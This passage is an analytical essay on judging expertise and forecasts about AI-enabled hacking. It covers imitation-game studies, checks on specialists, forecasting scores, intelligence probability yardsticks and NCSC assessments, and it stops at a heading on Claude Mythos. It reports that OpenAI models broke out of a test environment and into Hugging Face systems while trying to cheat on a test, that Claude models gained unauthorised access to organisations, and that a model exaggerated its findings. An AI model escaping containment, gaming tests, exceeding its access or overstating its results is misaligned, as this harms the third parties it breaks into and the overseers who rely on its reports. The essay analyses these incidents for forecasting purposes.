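Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. Practitioners usually have both. Others can acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with practitioners, but a clear book on the subject gives readers only the feeling that they understand it.

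Collins and Evans argue that someone with only interactional expertise can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. This matters for panels because researchers ask panellists for judgements, not working exploits. If they are right, a researcher who accepts only practitioners will turn away some useful panellists.

Researchers test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, also the basis of the Turing test for machines. A judge questions a member of a group and somebody pretending to belong to it, and tries to tell them apart by their answers. The first experiments, in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, found that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from full members, but could pick out people who were not. Colour-blind people, for example, passed as people with normal colour vision. The researchers, quoted in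 Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), attributed this to colour-blind people having heard others talk about colour all their lives. Blind people were also better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

Collins also tried it himself, after about a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, although he couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments. Collins (2016) recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to work out who was who. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The seven undecided specialists are better evidence than the two votes, since two people guessing at random would both pick Collins a quarter of the time.

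In 2015, after some years of less contact with the field, he repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more participants. Markers gave each anonymous answer 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
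| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins did nearly as well as the specialists. The scientists from the same department did barely better than the social scientists, although they had attended seminars on the subject. The markers who knew least gave everyone similar scores.

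These experiments are small and their subject is unusual. In the first game, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide differences in style. Collins and Evans warn that most imitation games compare groups, so the results don't certify any individual. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, also object that judges write their own questions, and some write harder ones than others. Their version gave everyone the same task, explaining how they would cross a street, and showed judges one answer at a time. This let them separate a judge's ability to spot pretenders from a general tendency to be suspicious. They too found evidence that people can pick up another group's tacit knowledge through immersion.

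Chatbots have since made fluency a weaker sign of immersion. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes chatbots built on a handful of fringe papers about gravitational waves. Their answers sounded professional but contradicted what physicists know. An ordinary chatbot's answers to the same basic questions matched the physicists'. So a candidate who answers a written test at home may be showing only that they have a chatbot, and a researcher who is not a physicist might not notice if the answers came from a fringe one.

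### An official, an executive and an exploit developer

An official who supervised hacking operations until 2020 but never wrote an exploit probably had good interactional expertise then, but it fades without regular contact with practitioners. In the 2015 test, Collins was sure the physicists had one answer wrong. His own answer had been correct ten years earlier, and he had missed the change. He thought a short conversation would have fixed technical gaps of this kind.

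The loss of contact with people was harder to repair. When a promising signal arrived in September 2015, Collins saved emails about it from 45 people, but he knew only about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Without knowing the writers, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote. A retired official has the same difficulty judging a report that an AI system has broken into a defended network if they no longer know which of the people repeating it are careful.

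A security executive is harder to classify. Collins and Evans regard interactional expertise as a principal resource of people who manage technical projects, and an executive who argues with engineers every week may have plenty. One who mostly meets customers may only feel that they understand. A good test is whether the person can challenge a plausible argument. Collins once debated with the director of a large gravitational-wave detector, who said that the detector needed only to match the noise level of a smaller prototype. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration. It hadn't, and the director agreed that the new configuration could bring new kinds of technical noise. Similarly, a researcher could tell the executive that a model has compromised a simulated company network and so could compromise a real one of the same size. An executive with interactional expertise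 should ask whether anyone was defending the simulated network.

The working exploit developer has contributory expertise, but only in part of the subject. The astronomers' low scores suggest that little expertise carries over to a neighbouring speciality. A developer who attacks phones may know little about hospital networks and less about how AI companies train models. A developer who uses AI every day can judge well what it adds to their own work, but that use doesn't give them contributory expertise in building it.

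### When to trust a specialist's intuition

Specialists often answer from intuition, and some intuitions are much better than others. Daniel Kahneman had long studied where expert judgement fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose judgement works. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Quick feedback helps people connect a result with the judgement that led to it.

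Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak, and they can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Experts are also usually skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts but poor at noticing fraud.

Judging the severity of a software bug meets both conditions in part. Programs behave in regular ways, and a researcher who thinks a flaw is exploitable can write the exploit and find out, sometimes within days. It is harder to find out how much damage the flaw would do in the world. Software makers first fix the flaws that experts call severe, so attackers may never use them, in which case nobody learns whether the rating was right. Researchers therefore tend to check severity ratings against other people's ratings, as in the penetration-testing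 experiment by Yu and colleagues or the contractors' review of bug reports by Claude Mythos. These checks measure whether raters agree, but raters who learned the same habits can agree on a wrong rating.

An adversary's intent is much harder to judge. Adversaries hide their plans and plant false cues, and an analyst may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right, or never find out. If an analyst warns of an attack and it doesn't come, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the attack. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly and photo interpreters among those that perform well. An intelligence service that reliably identifies equipment in photographs may therefore still be unreliable at judging what its owner intends to do with it.

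Forecasts of AI progress three years ahead fail the second condition almost completely. A forecaster who began in 2020 has had time to see the results of only two forecasts that don't overlap. Progress has some regularity, since several measures of AI capability have grown at a fairly steady rate for a while, but small changes in the rate matter a great deal over three years. AISI made two estimates, three months apart, of the doubling time for the length of cyber task that models can complete. One implies about 23-fold growth over three years and the other about 200-fold, and no one has practised judging which is more likely.

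### Six checks on a specialist

An outsider can check a specialist's claim to expertise in several ways, and candidates can game all of them.

| Check | What it can show | How to game it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited discoveries | The person or their team found real flaws | Report many trivial flaws, or take credit for work by a colleague or an AI model | People who sell flaws or find them for a government |
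| Competition results | Skill at set tasks under time pressure | Join a strong team, or get unauthorised help from AI | Operators who must stay anonymous, and people whose work is slow |
| Work samples | How the person handles a real problem | Submit somebody else's work | People whose work is classified or belongs to a client |
| Peer nomination | Reputation among colleagues | Friends nominate one another | Newcomers, loners and people whose colleagues may not name them |
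| Seed questions | Calibration on questions with known answers | Look up or get hold of the answers | People with practical skill who rarely think in numbers |
| Blind cross-rating | Whether specialists find the person's answers convincing | Have a chatbot write the answers, or hint at one's identity to friends | People who work well but explain badly |

AI has weakened the first three checks. A long list of flaws credited to a candidate used to show skill, but now a good AI model may have found them. A researcher can recover some of the list's value by asking the candidate to explain one discovery in conversation, including what they tried before it worked.

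Peer nomination is the usual way to identify experts when performance is hard to measure. Kahneman and Klein write that studies of skilled professionals most often define experts as the people whom colleagues regard as the best. They want colleagues to agree on who these people are, and the agreement to reflect real successes. Fire captains can judge success by how far each other's fires spread, but colleagues in an intelligence service may know only who writes persuasively.

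Most of these checks also favour people who work in public. A vulnerability researcher who sells exploits to a government is not listed in vendors' credits for reported flaws, enters few contests and cannot show anyone their best work. A panel that requires a public record will therefore consist largely of people who report flaws to the companies that can fix them. They may be just as skilled, but they see less of how a government uses exploits, and a question about espionage may depend on that knowledge.

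For such people, a fresh work sample is probably the best check. The researcher gives the candidate an unfamiliar program with a known flaw and watches them work for a day, with or without AI as the study requires. The candidate can show their skill without disclosing past work, though some will refuse because their methods are also secret. The test is expensive, and somebody competent has to choose the program and judge the attempt. There is no comparable test for people who recruit spies. For intelligence analysts, a researcher could write seed questions about old cases from declassified government files, and exclude any analyst who worked on those cases.

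Blind cross-rating needs less time from outsiders. Candidates answer the same few questions, then mark each other's answers without knowing who wrote them. The researcher can then assess each person by both the marks they receive and the marks they give. Collins thinks recognising a right answer shows nearly as much understanding as producing one. In the 2015 test, specialist markers put the gravitational-wave physicists 8 points above the scientists from the same department. Two physicists from another university put the gap at 4 points on average, and the ordinary social scientists put it at only 2. The researcher should discard the marks people give themselves, since Collins gave himself 28 and the specialists gave him 25.

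A group with a shared mistake would pass this test, because its members would all mark the mistake as correct. Adding answers from two or three people with a proven record and two or three fluent outsiders would help. If the candidates cannot tell the two sets of answers apart, their opinions of each other are weak evidence of expertise. Holding the test in person or over a video call would keep most chatbots out.

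### Turning practical knowledge into exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) applies a similar idea to AI models instead of people. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which people usually learn by working in a lab. They left out explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include an image, and every question lists several statements. An answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones.

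The test's designers reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The marking explains much of the experts' low score. An expert who is right about each of five statements 75% of the time gets the whole question right only 24% of the time, if the errors are independent. The model was marked the same way, so the comparison is still fair.

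Developers now use the test routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) placed Beam, a new AI model, among the highest-performing models on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions. The report also gives results on a newer test of the same kind, for which biosecurity experts chose the subjects.

The meaning of a high score is less clear. Knowledge is no longer tacit once a virologist has written it down as a question, so the test covers only the practical knowledge that experts can put into words when pressed. In Collins and Evans's terms, this is closer to interactional than to contributory expertise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A model that outscores the experts may be a very good adviser, but only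 an experiment with people in a laboratory would show how much its advice helps a beginner.

*Grading the Unspoken* (2026) tries to test tacit reasoning in theoretical physics. Experts wrote a small set of questions whose answers depend on steps that published papers usually leave out. They grade each of a model's answers on five levels, from making accurate statements to reconstructing the missing steps. This shows where the model's understanding stops, which a single right or wrong mark can't. But the method needs people who know the missing steps, and there may be few of them in narrow fields.

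Such tests are less necessary for hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and anyone with a suitable target can check. They would be more useful for the judgements hackers make around an exploit, such as which of ten weak leads to pursue, or when a defender's silence means they have noticed the intrusion. Intelligence services could write test questions from closed cases, but publishing them would teach adversaries the lessons of those cases.

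### Domain skill and forecasting skill

Someone who passes every check above may still be bad at predicting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to AI developments that later happened.

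| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
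| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI. If each row is counted as an event that happened, the experts' mean Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But four questions are a small sample, and these are related, so one surprise about the general pace of AI affects all of them.

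Experts' forecasts on AI were more accurate than superforecasters', but this fits a general optimism about technology at least as well as it fits special insight into AI. On both AI and climate, experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did, and they were more accurate where progress turned out to be fast. Experts expected carbon-capture machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

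Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, so knowledge and practice do help. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

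Later results show the same underestimation. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, luck could explain part of the result, but not all of the five-year error in the forecast.

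Specialists in hacking and espionage have no comparable public forecasting record. Until they have one, a researcher with a question about AI capabilities in 2029 could divide the work between specialists and forecasters. Exploit developers can identify which task would change what a ransomware gang can attempt if an AI could do it. People with good forecasting records can then estimate when a model will manage that task. They should start from the trend in AI capabilities and explain any departure from it.

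## Intelligence agencies' published judgements and their record

Intelligence agencies make forecasts as part of their work, and they have published a few about AI and hacking. Britain's NCSC published one in January 2024 and another in May 2025. Both gave dates and used probability words with fixed meanings. In June 2026, the NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries issued a much vaguer warning.

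### From secret sources to a published sentence

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with public sources, academic work and what companies tell them, and they ask partners in government and industry for expert input. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), analysts should separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest on assumptions, compare rival explanations, and keep a version with references to the main evidence on both sides. They should also explain any change from earlier judgements and resist pressure to make their judgements suit a policy.

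The public version of an intelligence assessment omits the references, so someone reading one from the NCSC can't tell whether a sentence about zero-days came from an intercepted message, a security vendor's report or a conversation with an AI company.

Under the same standards, a judgement should be falsifiable, which means it needs a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe. The probability word needs a fixed meaning because people read such words very differently. In 1961, US military planners thought the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of working, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

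A probability yardstick assigns a range of probabilities to each word used to express likelihood, such as "likely". The British yardstick appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American one is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203 from the ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| British term | Range | American term | Range |
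|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

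The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round, and there is no word for exactly 50%. The American ranges have no gaps, but some are so wide that "unlikely" can mean anything from one chance in five to nearly one in two.

The UK government prefers to express probabilities in words because numbers would look too precise for judgements that mostly lack quantitative data. This is a weak reason to leave out the numbers, since a range such as "25 to 35%" is exactly as precise as the word it defines.

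US and British intelligence agencies distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which describes how solid its basis is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who judges an attack unlikely based on one doubtful source would have low confidence, because the next report could change that judgement. The ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, but neither NCSC assessment of AI includes a rating.

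US analysts don't always follow ICD 203. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used its framework.

### Three statements in two and a half years

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with phishing and researching their targets. It judged that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined as AI with a transformative impact on society.

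Judging by public evidence, this forecast was right. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack that it still believed was the first documented case of one carried out at scale largely without human involvement. But the NCSC did not define "advanced uses", and a state that had achieved them in 2024 would probably not have announced it. The forecast also assumed that there would be no breakthrough, so the NCSC could have blamed a breakthrough if the forecast had been wrong.

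The same assessment includes a table forecasting how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over two years, and these forecasts were less accurate. For moving from one machine to another inside a network, the NCSC expected "minimal uplift" for the most capable states and none for novices. By September 2025, according to Anthropic, a state-backed group was using AI to do much of that work. The group's members could probably have done it themselves, so they may have gained only speed, but that is also a form of uplift.

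By May 2025 the NCSC had changed its emphasis. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. It dropped its earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough and warned that "technical surprise is likely". It did not explain these changes, although it should have under its own standards.

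The NCSC's 2025 assessment also judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", and added that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop. Later events tested this forecast. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year.

On the yardstick, the analysts' two probability words meant a chance of about 65% for a surprise and about 30% for full automation. If full automation could only come as a surprise, these figures imply that a surprise would bring it nearly half the time (0.30/0.65 is 46%), which a reader who saw only the word "unlikely" would not have guessed.

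The third statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), came from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of six agencies said they expected leading AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

The statement contains no yardstick terms and doesn't specify what will have happened when the months are up. In *Intel agencies*, CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities, then restricted, would be widely available within the year. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives, took it to support what his committee had heard, that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. Neither claim is in the text. No event could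 prove the agencies wrong, because "months" has no upper limit.

It is also hard to tell what the agencies knew that others didn't. CyberScoop noted that they cited no classified sources and that public experts had been giving similar warnings for months. Published tests could account for much of the change since 2025. Over the winter, AISI, which works with the NCSC on advice to businesses, had sharply cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks. Some agencies had sounded calmer shortly before. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, which New Zealand's NCSC wrote after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said that other leading models could find flaws but did not automatically turn them into working exploits.

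### "Fully", "advanced" and whose attack it was

Six months after the NCSC called full automation unlikely, Anthropic reported a case that came close to it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding what data to take.

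Security specialists doubted the 80-90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. One problem is that nobody can say what it is a percentage of. In one example from Anthropic's report, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was at most 14%. The human share of the important decisions would be much larger. Anthropic also wrote that the model often exaggerated its findings, so the attackers had to check its results, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

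No human had such a role in the cases of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026). The models were looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a warning that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards.

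Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) later disclosed more cases, in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On August 4, AISI reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the model was meant to have internet access for that test.

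Whether the NCSC was wrong depends on which of its words a reader insists on.

| Condition | State-backed campaign, 2025 | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | No, people approved the main steps | Yes |
| End to end | No, people chose the targets | Yes |
| Advanced | Doubtful, since the group used mostly standard tools | Probably |
| Hostile attacker | Yes | No, a company was testing its own models |

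"Advanced" is the hardest condition to settle. A campaign that relied on widely available tools doesn't qualify if the word describes the technique, but it may if the word describes the organisation of the attack or the quality of the targets. OpenAI itself described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in the July incident, according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). OpenAI has mixed motives for using that phrase about its own product, but the intrusion itself supports the description.

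The last row matters most. The NCSC was assessing the threat from states and criminals, so it probably meant attacks by them, which would exclude both cases. But it wrote about the "development" of such attacks, and one could fairly say that such an attack had been developed once models carried one out, whoever owned the models.

The same defence does not apply to the follow-up sentence, in which the NCSC wrote, without a probability word, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". As a claim about what was technically necessary, it was wrong by July 2026. The first fully automated intrusion came from a test, but that would have made little difference to an organisation that had planned its defences around slow human attackers.

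A better forecast would have named the event, for example: "It is unlikely that, by 31 December 2026, a Five Eyes government will publicly attribute to a state or criminal group an intrusion in which nobody intervened between the choice of target and the theft of data." People could still argue about what counts as intervening, but not about whose attack it was or whether the deadline had passed. However, this forecast would not count attacks that governments noticed and kept quiet about.

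### Scoring "unlikely"

Taking "unlikely" as 30%, the middle of the British range, gives these Brier scores for the 2025 forecast:

- if the event happens: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- if it does not: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The NCSC did nearly twice as badly as someone who always answers 50% (0.25) if the Hugging Face incident counts, and much better if it doesn't. The score changes by 0.40 depending on how a few words are interpreted. The choice of number within the British range matters less. The penalty for an event that happens is 0.56 at 25% and 0.42 at 35%. Under the American range for "unlikely", the penalty could be between 0.30 and 0.64.

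A bad score on one forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was careless, because events with a 30% chance ought to happen three times in ten. If a share *q* of all the events an agency calls unlikely do happen, its average score is

0.49q + 0.09(1 − q) = 0.09 + 0.4q

This stays below 0.25 as long as *q* is under 40%. One case is weak evidence about *q*. Suppose an agency is either well calibrated, so that events it calls "unlikely" happen 30% of the time, or complacent, so that they happen 60% of the time. If one such event happens, that favours complacency by only 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours good calibration by 7 to 4. Judging an agency takes dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes, and the NCSC has published only a few about AI.

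### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Canada is the best-studied exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. On 50 forecasts that both judged, they agreed 90% of the time.

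The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases they were on the right side of 50%, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split this score into three parts:

mean Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of forecast events that happened. Somebody who knew only that share and gave it as every forecast would score 0.240. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. It accounts for nearly all of the analysts' success, though their calibration error was also small.

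This error came mainly from too much caution. Events to which the analysts gave a 25% chance happened less often than that, and those they put at 75% happened more often. The caution was greater on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that a simple formula corrected most of it:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here *f* is the original probability, *t* is the corrected one, and the best value of *a* was 2.2. The formula turns 30% into about 13%. Applying it to the NCSC's forecast would have raised the penalty from 0.49 to 0.75 if the event had happened. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction before studying their own forecasts. The warning is well founded for AI, since forecasters in the tournaments described earlier mostly gave progress too low a probability.

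Several features of the study make it a poor guide to forecasts about AI. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, noted that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while the NCSC was looking about 20 months ahead. They also suspected that many questions were easy, because over half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01. Experts rated the difficulty only afterwards, when a question can look easier than it was. A follow-up by the study's own researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts made in words and again found good calibration and too much caution. It found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the success.

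The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out may matter more. About 16% of the analysts' unconditional forecasts used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert to a number. Of those with numbers, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event well enough. When Mandel and Barnes put rough values on the unclear cases, the mean score rose only to 0.090, and a similar test for the vague ones gave 0.097. The NCSC's forecast about full automation would probably have been an unclear case, as would much of any agency's output on AI, because AI has no equivalent of an election result or troops crossing a border.

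### A classified market against written reports

US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network. Staff bought and sold shares in possible events with points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the group's estimate of that event's probability. Several hundred people took part regularly.

Researchers compared the market with 41 highly regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They drew 99 questions from the reports, such as whether two armed groups would clash by a certain date, and put them to the market. The reports' forecasts were in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The error in this table is the average distance between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gives 0.5.

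| Forecast | Mean error |
|---|---|
| The market | 0.302 |
| Readers' own opinions before reading the report | 0.371 |
| Probabilities the readers took from the reports and later news | 0.394 |
| Probabilities the readers took from the reports alone | 0.416 |

The market looks clearly better than the reports. It had later information, because the questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was no larger when the delay was longer, and most of the lead remained when readers took later news into account.

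A reanalysis of the same data weakens the conclusion. The probabilities that readers inferred from a report correlated with their beliefs before reading it (0.52), so the study partly measured those prior beliefs. The prior beliefs were about as accurate as the market on the Brier score. The reports seemed less accurate than either, probably in part because it is hard to turn a long text into one number. For 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' probabilities for the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points.

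That disagreement is the most useful result for anyone reading official statements about AI. Experienced analysts with the right clearances could disagree on whether a colleague's text implied a probability of 20% or 70%, even when interpreting the text was their only task. The June 2026 statement was for company boards, and most board members have no training as analysts.

The study is also relevant to the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, which *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls a misconception. The comparison was between the intelligence community's forecasts and the best method of combining forecasts in a public tournament, and part of the difference came from how the forecasts were combined. It did not show that amateurs know more than analysts with access to classified information.

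In both countries, events that analysts thought fairly unlikely happened even less often than they expected. Of 29 events that the American reports seemed to rate as around 30% likely, only one happened. Most of those forecasts were about whether politics somewhere would change abruptly, and usually it didn't. An analyst who expects abrupt change to be as rare in AI will tend to be surprised.

### A public forecast on a neighbouring question

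The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, asked about AI-enabled attacks in much more detail than any agency. Its question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened in December 2025 and covered the period to 1 July 2026. A "yes" required an attack that made substantial use of AI, a credible attribution to a state, and measurable disruption to critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries. A two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million counted as disruption, but spying alone did not.

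By the time the question closed, 67 people had made 327 forecasts. The final crowd estimate was 4%, and the answer was no, which gives a Brier score of 0.0016. That is much better than the NCSC's best possible score of 0.09, but the comparison is unfair because the 4% is the last estimate before the question closed, when forecasters had little to do but check that nothing had happened. The NCSC made its judgement 20 months before the end of 2026. At a steady rate, a 30% chance over 20 months is about an 11% chance over the six and a half months that the public question was open.

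The two forecasts also used different criteria. The public forecast required very little automation, since an attack counted if credible reports called it "AI-assisted", but the attacker had to be a state and the attack had to cause disruption. The 2025 espionage campaign would not have counted even if it had fallen within the forecast's dates, because it caused no disruption, and the Hugging Face incident would not have counted because no state was behind it. A person could therefore consistently have given 4% to this question and 90% to full automation in a laboratory.

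The public question was better at settling its terms in advance, so nobody needed to debate the meaning of "significant" when it closed. Its answer still depended on what had come to light. Anthropic first found three incidents in its test records, then a fourth that its search had missed, which it dates to January 2026. If a company can overlook an intrusion by its own model for seven months, a hostile state's use of AI could easily stay hidden past a deadline.

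### The incentive to warn

An agency that fails to foresee a serious attack can expect an inquiry, while one that warns of an attack that never comes can say that its warning helped. The Brier score penalises both errors equally, but Tetlock and Mellers observe that the public does not. Analysts whose only error was about a world war should not expect praise for their average score. When politicians punish the latest mistake, analysts learn to avoid repeating it. This changes how readily they raise the alarm but does not make them better at telling real threats from false ones.

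A low threshold makes sense if missing a threat costs far more than preparing for it. Suppose a hospital group can spend £1 million on faster updates and better backups that would save it £10 million in a serious AI-driven attack. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 10%. The NCSC's "unlikely", at 30%, was three times that, so a manager who read the word and did nothing would have misused a good forecast.

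This is a reason for an agency to say "prepare now", but not for it to inflate the probability. Precautions cost some readers more than others, and a reader whose precautions cost half the possible loss should act only if the probability is above 50%. Readers also learn less from inflated warnings. For example, readers might think a threat has a 20% chance of being real. If the agency warns of 90% of real threats and 20% of unreal ones, a warning raises that chance to 53%. If it warns of 90% of real threats and 60% of unreal ones, a warning raises it only to 27%.

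A false alarm would have done little harm in June 2026. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies recommended measures that they admitted were "not new", such as updating software promptly and limiting who can reach critical systems, and these are worth having anyway to protect against ordinary criminals. A false alarm does more harm when it leads organisations to rush a risky change, as some cryptographers feared would happen after the official statements of that December.

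The NCSC's formal assessments don't seem exaggerated. If its 2025 forecast was wrong, it understated the threat, even though a more alarming forecast would have better served the agency's interest in being heard. A more likely fault is that threat analysts reason from what they have seen attackers do, and attackers take time to adopt what the newest models make possible. The pressure to warn shows more in speeches and joint appeals, which don't have to follow the yardstick. In 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned that leading AI was already helping adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale, while, as The Record reported, AISI gave a more measured view of the model then in the news.

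An agency can urge action and make a checkable forecast in the same document. In June 2026 the six agency heads could have published their appeal alongside a single dated forecast worded in the terms of the probability yardstick. Company boards would then have had a reason to act and a way to check later whether the agencies had been right.

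## Security practitioners and AI labs on the same model: Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Within about nine weeks, Anthropic, its partners, its critics, AISI and a research group had published judgements of the model.

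Security practitioners and AI labs disagreed on several questions of fact: whether Mythos finds more flaws than older models do, whether it exploits them better, whether it can take over a defended network, and how much harm would follow. They also disagreed about which danger deserves attention first, which no test can settle. Much of the public argument reduced these questions to whether Mythos was "hype".

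### From 198 bug reports to thousands

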